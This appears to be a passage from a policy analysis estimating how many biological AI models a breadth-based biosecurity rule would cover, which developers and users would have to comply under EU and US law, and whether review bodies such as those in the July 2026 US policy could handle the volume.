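Models for engineering proteins and designing small molecules, mainly for drugs, make up nearly half of the database. General-purpose models account for about 13%. Epoch AI counted frontier chatbots such as GPT-5.2 as general-purpose, along with biological foundation models such as ESM3 and Evo 2. The rest are mostly specialised: tools for editing genes, designing vaccines or predicting how a pathogen will behave, and AI agents that help to plan research.

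The Global Risk Index started with 1,131 tools, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of seminar slides by a co-author of the index. A literature search found 890 of them, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45. The team judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, meaning abilities at the leading edge of the field, and then chose 57 for full assessment.

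The starting number is slightly uncertain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review that cites the published index, gives it as 1,107. The team may have removed duplicates, but neither source explains the difference of 24 tools. The difference is about 2% of the total, and both sources give 57 as the number of tools assessed.

The two totals are close by coincidence. The index covers tools from many years, while Epoch AI found about as many models in less than a year and a half. Faster development must explain some of that difference, since Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many of the index's tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Epoch AI's automated search probably also found more of the models described in obscure papers.

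The counts are also not independent. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index and started from search terms that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied, so a kind of model that the index's designers overlooked is probably missing from both.

### Three estimates

A regulator would need to know how many new models arrive each year. Epoch AI gives a starting month for its database but no end date. Its citation counts date from 2 February 2026, which suggests a window of about 17 months. Multiplying a count by 12/17 therefore gives a yearly rate. If the search stopped at the end of 2025, the yearly figures below are about 6% too low. If it continued until publication in late April, they are about 16% too high.

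The broadest kind of rule would follow the AI Safety Institute's definition and cover every biological model. Epoch AI's database is close to a direct count of these, because it describes its main subject in the institute's own words, minus the chemistry. The frontier chatbots have to come out first, since developers train them mainly on human text. Epoch AI doesn't report how many there are, but its figures on safeguards are enough to work it out. Some 3.2% of all the models have safeguards, which is about 38 models. The share is 95% among frontier chatbots and 1.4% among everything else. If *x* is the number of chatbots, then:

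0.95*x* + 0.014 × (1,196 − *x*) ≈ 38

This makes *x* about 22 or 23. Taking out 22 leaves 1,174 models, or roughly 830 a year.

That figure includes some systems that a rule limited to biology might not cover, such as the 200 or so models that design small molecules and the many research agents that are chatbots connected to biological software. But Epoch AI told its language model to skip several kinds of model that only interpret data, such as those for mass spectrometry, a method of identifying molecules by their mass. The institute's definition would include these because it covers "analysis".

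A narrower rule would cover only general-purpose models. Epoch AI's figure of 13% amounts to about 155 models, or 110 a year. Excluding the chatbots leaves about 133, or 95 a year.

The 133 models with Epoch AI's label are the nearest thing to a count of what a breadth trigger would cover, but the label doesn't depend on how many tasks a model performs at release. It applies to large models that "support multiple downstream tasks", which is closer to adaptability, or that their developers describe as "foundation", "general" or "platform" models. A count based strictly on tasks performed at release would probably be lower than 133. If a regulator relied on developers' descriptions, a developer could escape review by leaving the word "foundation" out of a paper.

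The instructions are also inconsistent about protein language models. They give ESM as an example of a general-purpose model but put models focused on one domain, "e.g., only proteins", in a specific category. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen et al., 2026) found that Epoch AI's data class both ESM-2 and ESM3 as general-purpose. Lesser-known protein language models could have ended up in either category.

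The third estimate is meant to address this by adding protein models that people can easily reuse, including structure predictors. In a hackathon paper, Manlangit and colleagues counted 361 protein-engineering models in Epoch AI's data. Adding all of them to the 133 gives 494, but many are of little use beyond a single job, such as scoring how well an antibody binds. Nobody has sorted the reusable ones from the rest. One rough guide is whether outsiders can download the weights, since they can't fine-tune a model without them. Epoch AI found open weights for about 23% of all models. If the share is the same among protein models, 83 of the 361 are open, and the total is about 215.

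The true number could be higher. Epoch AI let its language model record open weights only where a paper explicitly mentioned them, and some developers post weights alongside their code without mentioning them in the paper. About 58% of the models have public code for running them. If the same share of the protein models had open weights, they would add about 210 models instead of 83.

| A rule that covered | Models in the database | New models a year |
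|---|---|---|
| All biological AI models | About 1,175 | About 830 |
| General-purpose models, including frontier chatbots | About 155 | About 110 |
| General-purpose biological models | About 133 | About 95 |
| General-purpose biological models and reusable protein models | About 215, and at most about 495 | About 150, and at most about 350 |

If "most" refers to the number of models, the objection's first premise is, on these figures, true of the broadest rule but false of the narrower ones. Only about one in nine biological models in the database is general-purpose.

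But the premise is about the models that biologists *routinely use*, which are a small and unusual part of all models. General-purpose is the largest category among Epoch AI's 72 notable models. Chatbots account for some of this, and citations and prestigious journals are an imperfect guide to what laboratories run. Still, the category's size suggests that a rule could cover a ninth of all models but a much larger share of everyday work. The count is more useful for estimating how many reviews there would be than how many biologists would notice them.

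A rule that also applied to models already in use would start with a backlog. The two censuses together have about 2,300 entries, but some models appear in both, so the backlog could be around 2,000 under the broadest reading. The backlog under a breadth trigger can't be estimated the same way because the index has no general-purpose category.

### Missing and mislabelled models

The largest gap is in industry. Epoch AI says it has limited insight into the models biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for themselves. A company can use such a model for years without publishing a paper, so no literature search will find it. If a rule applied only before a model's release, it would not cover these models, and the census would count roughly the right set. If the rule applied before training, the total could be far higher, but there is no public figure.

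Some published models are missing too. Epoch AI couldn't retrieve 643 papers automatically. Its staff downloaded 478 of them and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy one at a time.

The searches may also have missed general-purpose models in particular. Epoch AI's published search terms for Semantic Scholar, one of its two indexes, cover particular uses such as protein design, codon optimisation and vaccine development, but don't include "foundation model" or "protein language model". A general-purpose model would turn up there only if its paper mentioned one of those uses. Epoch AI manually added the notable models it knew of and ran further searches elsewhere, so any missing models are probably lesser-known ones from smaller groups.

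On the other hand, labelling errors could have inflated the number, because general-purpose models are a small category and even a low error rate among the other models could add many to it. For example, if the language model had wrongly labelled 5% of the other models as general-purpose, more than 50 of the 155 would not belong there. Epoch AI revised its prompts several times, but without a hand-checked sample of the categories it is hard to know how large the error is.

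The database also counts different sizes of a model separately if the paper presents them as official versions. A developer that releases small, medium and large versions on the same day adds three entries, although a reviewer could probably deal with them together. Epoch AI also usually takes a model's publication date as its release date, so ESM3 is in the database even though its developer announced it in June 2024, before the window opened. Both practices make the yearly rates somewhat too high.

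An earlier Epoch AI dataset, which held 368 models in June 2025, can't settle these questions. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced it, said they had given priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. The increase from 368 to 1,196 therefore reflects a wider search at least as much as growth in the field.

Given these errors, I would not rely on the difference between 95 and 110 models a year, but the difference between about 100 and about 800 is too large for them to explain.

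### Fine-tuned versions

Developers made 253 of the 1,196 models, about 21%, by fine-tuning an existing model. ESM-2 is the most common starting point, with 58 models built on it. ProtBERT, an older protein language model, has 15, and AlphaFold 2 and the protein generator ProtGPT2 have seven each. Developers typically fine-tune a model to predict what a protein does, find the sites where other molecules bind to it, or estimate the effect of a mutation. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* reports that 60 of the 368 models in the earlier dataset, or 16%, had a base model listed, but the datasets are too different for the rise to mean much.

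If a rule covered all biological models, the total would already include the 253 models made from other models, so reviewing only base models would reduce the work by about a fifth, from 830 models a year to 650. Whether to review derivatives matters much more under a rule that covers only general-purpose models. If every model made from a covered one also needed review, the total could rise from 133 to as many as 386, or about 270 a year. That is an upper limit, because some of the 253 come from narrow models and others may be general-purpose models already, but derivatives of ESM-2 alone could add up to 58. Most of the added models would be specialised tools, so in practice the rule would no longer select models by breadth.

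These are only the derivatives described in papers. If a laboratory fine-tunes ESM-2 on its own enzyme measurements and never publishes the result, that model doesn't appear in any census. If the rule also covered unpublished models, the number of reviews would depend on how often biologists fine-tune models rather than how often they release them.

Reviewing only the base model avoids this, since one review of ESM-2 would replace 59. But the reviewer would have to foresee what others will do with the model. Evo 2's developers, like those of the first Evo, left out viruses known to infect humans, so a reviewer of the original model would have seen one with the dangerous data removed. As had happened with the first Evo, researchers later fine-tuned it on the kind of data that was left out. Chan and colleagues describe a study that used data from 110 such viruses and produced a model with a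 modest ability to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity.

ESM-2, ProtBERT, AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 all came out before September 2024. A new rule that covered only new base models would therefore not apply to these four or to the 87 models built on them.

The European Commission's guidelines take a middle position. A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute becomes a new provider, but its duties cover only the modification.

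For biological models, the test mostly comes down to the amount of data. Fine-tuning the whole model leaves the number of parameters the same, so in the usual rule of thumb for training compute it cancels out:

6 × parameters × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × parameters × original tokens

new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

Evo 2 trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, so a modified version would count as new only after training on another three trillion. If each of the 110 viruses had supplied a million letters, and the researchers had run through them all 100 times, the total would have been 11 billion letters, less than half a percent of the amount needed. The test would not have covered this case, and it would probably miss nearly all of the 253, because fine-tuning by definition uses a smaller dataset.

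In effect, the European test is a rule for reviewing base models only. It stops derivatives from adding to the count, but it does so by leaving out what the new data contain. It would also be awkward to apply, because developers seldom report the compute figures it requires. Epoch AI's earlier dataset lists fine-tuning compute for only 16 of its 368 models.

### How many of the models are dangerous?

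The objection's second premise is that most of the covered models pose little risk. The Global Risk Index seems at first to contradict it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports red ratings, meaning high concern, for 13 of the 57 tools (23%) and amber ratings, meaning case-by-case follow-up, for 15 (26%). Zakaria's slides list the remaining 51% as needing no immediate action. If nearly a quarter of all biological models were of high concern, a broad rule would look much more reasonable.

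But the 57 are not a random sample of the field. The team narrowed the list to tools that might have frontier capabilities, then chose among those for variety in their tasks, designs and "misuse-relevant capabilities". A tool was therefore more likely to be chosen if it could do something worrying that the others could not. This helps identify the tools that most need attention, but makes the sample a poor basis for estimating how common they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the 23% only as a share of "the highest-performing tools", though even that is slightly imprecise, since the team also chose for variety.

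Nobody scored the other 1,074 tools. If none of them would have been red, the share in the whole field is 13 out of 1,131, or 1.1%. If the 23% rate held for all 367 tools with possible frontier capabilities but for none of the rest, there would be about 84 red tools, or 7% of the field. The second premise is true in both cases, and would be true even if 23% of the whole field were red. But for each worrying model, a reviewer would have to look at about three harmless ones at 23%, 13 at 7%, and 86 at 1.1%.

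The index combines what a tool can do with how mature and available it is. A tool can therefore score higher because it is easy to get, and a red rating doesn't establish that it is dangerous. The team recommended evaluations and adversarial testing of the priority tools as a next step. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, so a review before release would come too late for them. Some of the worrying functions also have good uses. RAND's example is predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, which public health agencies also want to know. Chan and colleagues list EVEscape, a model that makes these predictions, among the tools for early warning.

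Direct tests would be better evidence, but they are still rare. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database, about 28, were reported to have been tested for dangerous abilities before release. Frontier chatbots account for 68% of those, which leaves about nine among the other 1,174 models. At least one of these, Google's AI Co-Scientist, is a research agent, not a biological model. Since 2024, testing has become routine for the leading chatbots but remains rare for the models that a breadth trigger would cover.

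Other evidence favours the objectors, though less directly. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked. The nearest case is the use of Evo and Evo 2 to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Training data also suggest that most developers are not working on pathogens. Among the 1,009 models whose data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, while 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a general archive of protein structures. This is only weak evidence, because general collections contain viral proteins too.

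None of this shows whether broad models are more dangerous than narrow ones, which is the premise of a breadth trigger. The index sorted its tools by purpose, and the names of the 57 have not been published, so outsiders can't check how many of the red ones perform many tasks. According to Manlangit and colleagues, protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action, but that category could include both a versatile protein language model and a program that does one thing.

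The answer would considerably change the case for the rule. If general-purpose biological models were rated red as often as the 57 were, reviewing 95 of them a year would find about 22 of high concern, compared with about one if the rate were 1.1%.

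## Which laboratories and companies would have to comply?

If a breadth trigger covered about 95 new biological models a year and applied only to the people who train them, it would bind at most about 95 development teams. A rule could also bind people who fine-tune a model or only run it. Whether it includes them affects how many people must comply far more than the exact definition of breadth does.

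### From one developer to millions of users

Meta is the only developer of ESM-2. A rule that also covered modifiers would apply to whoever made the 58 documented models built on ESM-2, plus an unknown number of people who never wrote a paper about theirs. Some of these projects are tiny. For example, Dannyang's *EvoNB_2*, posted on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, is a version of ESM-2 fine-tuned on about 7.66 million nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. It is one of five models from the same project, and its page showed 10 downloads in a month. If every modified model required a filing, this project could need five, even though hardly anyone else uses it.

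The number of people who run ESM-2 is much larger, but nobody knows how large. Facebook's Hugging Face page for the 650-million-parameter version showed 2,135,162 downloads in a single month in mid-2026, and that is only one of six sizes. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the model. A program that fetches the model every time it starts can add thousands of downloads, while a university that keeps one copy on a shared computer may add one download for 40 users.

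AlphaFold could have thousands of users or millions, depending on whether reading a stored prediction counts as use. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reported that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the AlphaFold database. Many of them probably never ran the model, because the database holds more than 200 million structures that Google DeepMind has already predicted, and a visitor only has to look one up. The company's AlphaFold Server does run the model, AlphaFold 3, on request. It had made more than 8 million predictions for "thousands of researchers".

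Counting a model's users can quickly become impossible, as happened with AlphaGenome. Until January 2026, scientists could use it only through Google DeepMind's servers, where more than 3,000 of them were sending about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). The company then open-sourced the model, so scientists can now run copies that the company cannot count.

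Bloomfield and colleagues want models evaluated before release, a duty that falls on whoever releases the model, not on the biologists who later use it. A rule that made every user register would be overbroad by almost any standard, but requiring evaluations before release doesn't do that. Large usage figures therefore don't show that millions of people would have to comply, though they do show how many would lose out if a developer delayed or withdrew a popular model.

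### Duties for developers, modifiers and users

There are reasons to put some duty on developers, modifiers and users alike. Before release, a developer can still keep the weights private or leave dangerous data out of the training set. A modifier knows what the added data contain, which the developer could only guess, and only the user knows what the work is for.

Existing rules in Europe and the US divide the duties very differently. The table shows the European duties, as Hopkins describes them for developers, next to those in the US Government policy of July 2026.

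| | EU AI Act, if the model counts as general-purpose | US policy on high-risk life-sciences research |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep documentation and share information with regulators. For models with systemic risk, also evaluate safety and reduce risks before release | If federally funded, compare the project with the policy's definitions. No review of the model itself |
| Modifier | The same duties, limited to the modification, and only above a third of the original compute | Same as for a developer |
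| User | None under the rules for general-purpose models | If applying for a federal life-sciences grant, attest in writing whether the planned work would make a biological agent more dangerous |

The European duties apply mainly before anyone uses the model, whereas the American ones matter most when somebody proposes to make something with it.

Modifiers are the hardest group to deal with. A compute threshold leaves out nearly all biological fine-tuning, while a duty on every modifier would cover projects like the nanobody models. *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that studies by the Commission's research arm proposed behavioural tests for deciding when a model has changed enough to count as "new". This suits biology better in principle, because a small dataset of viral sequences can change what a model can do. In practice,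 someone would have to test the modified model to find out whether the rule applied, which is much of the work a trigger is supposed to save.

Companies that host models could also have duties. Microsoft offers ESM-2 to its cloud customers through Foundry (*facebook-esm2-t33-650m-ur50d*), and NVIDIA lists the model in its own catalogue, though neither company trained it. A regulator could require hosts to check that a model has passed review before they list it. This would apply to a small number of large companies with compliance departments, but it would not stop anyone who already has the weights from posting them elsewhere.

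### Who builds the models

Universities produce the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's database, followed by research institutes and then companies. Companies account for a much larger share of the 72 notable models. A rule covering every biological model would therefore apply mostly to academic groups. Limiting it to the best-known models would make companies a much larger share of those that have to comply.

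The contrast is probably weaker for biological models alone. The database includes about 22 frontier chatbots, and if all of them are among the notable models, they make up nearly a third of that group. Epoch AI also counted a model as notable if a prominent group had made it, which favours famous companies and universities. Epoch AI has information on institutions and countries for only about 72% of models.

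Joint work complicates who has to comply. Of the 865 models with data on organisations, 249 (29%) came from collaborations between organisations in more than one country. Epoch AI thinks the true share is higher, because it records where an organisation has its headquarters, not where its researchers work. If a university in Toronto and a company in Boston train a model together, a rule has to specify which of them files, or else both will file or neither will.

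Developers are also spread across many countries. Zakaria reports that the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. In Epoch AI's more recent data, the United States and China together account for most models. Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland come next, with far fewer.

The largest models were more concentrated in the US, at least in 2024. Bloomfield and colleagues used an earlier Epoch AI dataset to check author affiliations for 59 publications on biological sequence models. 58% of the publications had an author based in the US, 19% had one in the UK, and 14% each had one in China and Germany. These shares overlap because some publications had authors in several countries. Among the 20 models trained with the most compute, 18 had a US-based author, and one of the two exceptions was a modified version of a Meta language model.

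These figures give a rough idea of how far an American law could reach. If one US author were enough to bring a model under the law, it would have covered 18 of the 20 largest models but missed 42% of the publications. That assumption is generous, because a project based abroad can have a US co-author. The sample also leaned towards models that did well on benchmarks or were downloaded often, so the share of all models beyond the law's reach was probably higher. This limit would affect a breadth trigger more than it would affect a rule for the largest models, because a model can perform many tasks without being especially large.

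### What each kind of law leaves out

A government needs some legal connection to a developer before it can impose a duty. The government may be funding the work, or the developer may be in its territory or selling or distributing a model in its market.

#### Federal funding

The July 2026 policy binds researchers who receive or apply for federal life-sciences money, the institutions that receive it and the agencies that give it out. The institutions must check even the projects that a foundation or a company pays for. Each year, they must also report to their main federal funder any privately funded work of the kinds the policy restricts. A breadth trigger tied to funding in the same way would cover most American university groups, even if no federal money went into the model itself.

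A company that takes no federal funding has no binding duties under the policy. The policy "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight if they do the kinds of research it covers, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. That warning is a real threat to a start-up hoping for a government grant, but little threat to Meta. A footnote acknowledges that stopping dangerous research at every American organisation would require a new statute.

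If breadth-based review were a condition of funding, it would bind the universities that build most of the models but miss many of the companies behind the prominent ones. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argued that evaluations should be mandatory regardless of who pays. They pointed to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models and expected industry's share of the leading models to grow as training became more expensive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has made a similar complaint about the November policy on DNA orders, and wants Congress to extend that policy to everyone it leaves out.

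Existing law offers little to build on. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only federal biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain listed pathogens and toxins. The program does not cover protein models.

The funding rules restrict some computational work through the policy's exception for "entities of concern". If the government lists China as a country of concern, as seems likely, a federally funded group could not rely on the exemption for computational research when part of the work took place in China. China is one of the two largest producers of these models, so the exception could affect many ordinary collaborations on both broad and narrow models.

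#### Access to a market

The EU's rules depend on access to its market, not on funding or location, so they would apply to companies like Meta if those companies' biological models counted as general-purpose. The main gap is the Act's research exemption, but Hopkins explains that it covers only models developed *solely* for scientific research, not commercial models such as the largest version of ESM3.

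It isn't always obvious whether a university group developed a model "solely" for research. Academics may build a protein design tool for their own experiments, post the weights under a licence that allows any use, and later learn that drug companies run it every day. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics against assuming that the Act can't apply to them. They first have to work out whether they have made a regulated model or system, which is legally uncertain, and then whether their own actions make them its provider. A doctoral student about to upload a model probably can't put these questions to lawyers, as a large company can.

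Open-source developers get further relief. According to *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide from the accountancy and advisory firm BDO, providers of general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from several duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemptions include maintaining technical documentation and supplying information to companies that build on the model, but providers must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If ESM-2 counted as general-purpose and its licence qualified, Meta's remaining duties would be fairly light and have little to do with biosecurity, since a summary of training content doesn't show whether the model can help to design a pathogen. The open version of ESM3 might not get this relief, because Qureshi and colleagues describe it as free for academic and research purposes, and a licence limited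 to those purposes probably doesn't qualify.

A developer outside the EU who qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to appoint an authorised representative in Europe either. The EU could then claim authority over a foreign group that releases open weights, but would have nobody in Europe to contact about it.

#### National borders

An American statute could close the gap for private companies, but it would be hard to enforce against foreign developers of open-weight models. A US regulator would have little power over a university in Shanghai or Zurich with no American funding, offices or customers, and anyone in the United States with an internet connection could still download the university's model. Zakaria adds that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing power, so export controls on advanced chips would give governments little leverage, and that nobody can recall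 a tool after its open release.

The regulator could instead target people within its borders, by making hosts remove unreviewed models or by forbidding Americans to use them. Forbidding use would bring back the duty on users and its problems of scale. Bloomfield and colleagues preferred common international standards, partly to stop developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. But they thought countries with the most advanced AI should prioritize effective evaluations, even if that made standards less uniform. The case for that was stronger when nearly all the largest models were American. For broad models of moderate size, a country acting alone would burden its own laboratories and leave foreign competitors free to release similar tools.

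### How prepared are the developers?

Only about 30 of the models in Epoch AI's database (2.5%) have a documented risk assessment from before their release. Epoch AI counts formal processes such as analysing how someone might misuse the model or consulting biosecurity experts, which are less demanding than testing the model for dangerous abilities. Frontier chatbots account for 60% of the assessed models, which leaves about 12 assessments among the other 1,174 models, or 1%. Even if all 12 were for general-purpose biological models, more than 90% of that group would have no documented assessment.

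Some developers may have assessed their models without mentioning it in a paper, so the true rate is probably higher. Others may have seen nothing to assess, such as a group whose model predicts how well an enzyme tolerates heat, so a low rate doesn't mean that most developers were careless.

Opponents of a broad rule can cite the figure as evidence that the field isn't equipped to comply. If about 1% of developers have done a formal assessment, very few have the staff or experience to do one, and a mandate would leave the rest looking for help from a small number of biosecurity specialists. Supporters can reply that the low figure is why they want a rule. Before the period Epoch AI covered, a group of protein designers publicly pledged in the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments to evaluate their models before release. The pledge covered only its signatories, so the database can't show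 whether they kept it, but the pledge did not make assessment normal across the field.

Bloomfield and colleagues favor regulation, but their explanation of why voluntary assessment falls short supports both sides of the debate. They blame academic pressure to publish quickly, developers' lack of biosecurity expertise, and the absence of standard methods. A mandate addresses the pressure to publish, because rivals can no longer get ahead by skipping the assessment. It doesn't by itself provide expertise or methods. If it took effect before developers had both, it would mostly produce paperwork, and groups without access to biosecurity experts might stop releasing models.

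The severity of the shortage depends on what the rule requires. With a template, many groups could write two pages on their model's training data and likely misuses. RAND is developing a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans that developers enter, although it would not certify that the model is safe. Few academic groups could test whether their model helps make a virus more transmissible, and most people would not want them to attempt such a test.

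Under the July policy, any university or other institution that proposes or supports federally funded research that could make a biological agent more dangerous must set up a review body of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences. This body could also review models, but the policy doesn't require any of its members to understand machine learning. A protein design group in a computer science department may also be at a university that does no work on pathogens and has no such body. Large companies are better prepared. Google DeepMind had published a safety framework with commitments on biosecurity evaluations by August 2024, and the leading laboratories already assess their chatbots' biological risks. A breadth trigger tied to federal funding would therefore apply mainly to university groups, which have the least experience of this work, and would exempt any company that takes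 no federal money.

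## Could reviewers handle the volume?

The objection's third premise is that few people are qualified to review what developers file, and that a broad rule would keep them busy with harmless models while dangerous ones waited. No US agency routinely reviews biological AI models. The closest existing system is the one the US government created in July 2026 for experiments on pathogens. It doesn't cover most purely computational work, but reviews under a breadth trigger would probably use its procedure and some of its people.

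### How a file moves through the July 2026 system

The policy makes the scientist the first reviewer. Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, who leads the project, must decide whether the work is or could become dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution then certifies the application, under penalty of law. If the answer is no (a *negative attestation*), the application goes through the usual scientific review. If the work could become dangerous gain-of-function research, it takes a longer route:

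1. The investigator and the institution's review entity, a committee of at least five life scientists, write an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying.
2. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that no dangerous work takes place.
3. The agency passes the file to a single independent body that serves the whole government.
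4. That body makes a recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", and the agency decides.
5. If the agency funds the project, the institution's committee checks the plan at least once a year.

The whole process will often take longer than 90 days. The 90 days start only when the independent body receives the file, so the time a university spends preparing it doesn't count. The policy doesn't treat a missed deadline as approval, so an applicant whose review runs late has to wait. A 30-day route is open only to research that responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security, and few protein models would qualify.

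Investigators have reasons to declare too many projects and reasons to declare too few. They can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years if they deliberately make a false negative attestation, which should encourage nervous applicants to declare anything doubtful. But declaring a project means two rounds of paperwork and a long wait. The number of files depends on which pressure is stronger, and it is too early to know that.

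Whether reviewers could handle the volume also depends on how people read the definitions. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording could complicate the rules. For example, the policy covers work that experts would expect to have a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". A breadth trigger would have a similar problem with the phrase "a wide range of tasks".

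Agencies are supposed to check every attestation for a proposal they may fund, to catch what investigators miss. The independent body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations a year, chosen at random. That could be a lot of work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 funding round, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). With three rounds a year, that is about 100,000 applications. NIH currently considers roughly the top two-thirds for funding, and auditing a quarter of those would mean about 17,000 audits a year. That would take five or six full-time reviewers at half an hour per audit, or about 22 at two hours.

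The body can choose to audit far fewer attestations. One passage of the policy could also mean that agencies send it only the attestations for proposals that already look risky, which would leave much less to audit. But an audit that small would miss most of the investigators who wrongly attested that their work was safe.

### Are the review bodies running?

The independent body had not yet been created on 12 August, when *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) summarised the policy for a federation of American biology societies. Agencies had 90 days to create it, a period that ended on 18 October if counted from the date on the policy, or 26 October if counted from its public release. The policy requires the body to name its members, but the government does not appear to have published a membership list, a charter or a budget. It is therefore unclear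 whether the body has begun work or how many staff it has.

A late start matters because the policy stops work until reviewers are ready. Cobb notes that research NIH suspended in 2025 as potentially dangerous stays suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system. The new body could face a queue on its first day. If a breadth trigger worked the same way, every covered model would have to wait, and at 95 models a year, a six-month delay would leave nearly 50 waiting before the first review.

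Universities are further along. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says a 2014 policy already required review entities at federally funded institutions that worked with any of 15 listed agents and toxins. Those institutions could use members of their existing biosafety committees as reviewers. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) describes one such entity at a Texas university, made up of the biosafety committee without its community members.

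The new policy extends this duty to more institutions, but two passages conflict on how many. One requires a review entity only at institutions that propose or support research that could be dangerous. The other requires one by mid-January 2027 at every institution that receives any federal life-sciences funding, and Cobb describes the rule the same way. Under the second passage, even a university that does no pathogen work would need a review entity if it took federal money for protein design.

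Many of the same people may soon have other new duties. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a biosafety policy that would extend the agency's rules on genetic engineering to all biohazards, while removing unnecessary requirements for low-risk research. Covering more hazards would add to biosafety committees' work, but dropping those requirements would reduce it, so the net effect is hard to predict.

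Like the university committees, the independent body doesn't have to include anyone who understands machine learning. The policy names more than a dozen fields for it, including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, but not AI, though the body can add others. Members must also confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. In a small field, that could exclude many of the people best able to judge a protein model, because they have worked with its developers.

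### What past reviewers have handled

The earlier US system for reviewing research on pandemic pathogens handled very few cases. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a panel to review research expected to create, transfer or use pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency, lists four projects. Two had passed scientific review in 2013, before a federal pause halted such experiments in 2014, and reached the panel in 2018. The panel accepted both with changes, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) released the money in 2019. NIH referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024, and the panel turned down the risky parts of both.

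Critics thought the panel should have reviewed more cases. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, complains that it never reviewed NIH-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH reportedly concluded that those experiments did not meet the criteria (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, 2025). Britschgi also writes that the panel let almost all of its cases proceed unmodified, but by ASPR's account the panel recommended changes to two projects and rejected parts of the others.

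Four projects in about eight and a half years is less than one every two years. A rule that covered 95 models a year would produce about 200 times as many cases. But the panel's total was low because NIH referred few projects, so it doesn't show how fast the panel could work. The total may also leave out projects that scientists withdrew after referral, because HHS did not publish how many there were, if any. The Congressional Research Service found that no other department had set up a comparable process, so there is no second panel for comparison.

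The older rules on dual-use research covered much more. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents and toxins. Reviewers then had to decide which of these were "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could misuse to do serious harm. Agencies report the number of confirmed cases to the White House but not to the public. GAO has recommended that HHS publish more about its risk reviews.

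This is some of the best evidence against the third premise. A few hundred projects a year is comparable to the narrower estimates for a breadth trigger, and institutions and agencies handled that many for years. However, the first questions were fairly easy ones about whether the project used one of 15 agents or toxins and whether it could have one of seven listed effects. Many projects also lasted several years, so the number of new ones each year was lower than 200 to 300.

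In 2025 the government tried a much faster search, with poor results. An executive order in May introduced a broad definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. On 18 June NIH told grantees how it would apply the definition and, on its *News & Announcements* page, gave them until 30 June to check all their projects against it. NIH suspended about 40 projects in July. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. NIH's deputy director also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards for possible suspension.

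People on both sides of the debate criticised the outcome. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included research long recognised as essential to public health. Britschgi reports that critics of gain-of-function research were unhappy because the list included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi but almost no virology. One of them, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, said that dozens of projects on coronaviruses and avian flu should have been on the list. He blamed NIH's virology staff for not reporting them.

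These critics all had positions to defend, and Ebright's explanation is only an allegation. But if both complaints are even partly right, the search both caught harmless work and missed dangerous work. A breadth trigger that relied on quick self-assessment could fail in the same way. More reviewers at the end of the process wouldn't help with the missed cases, because they would never see them.

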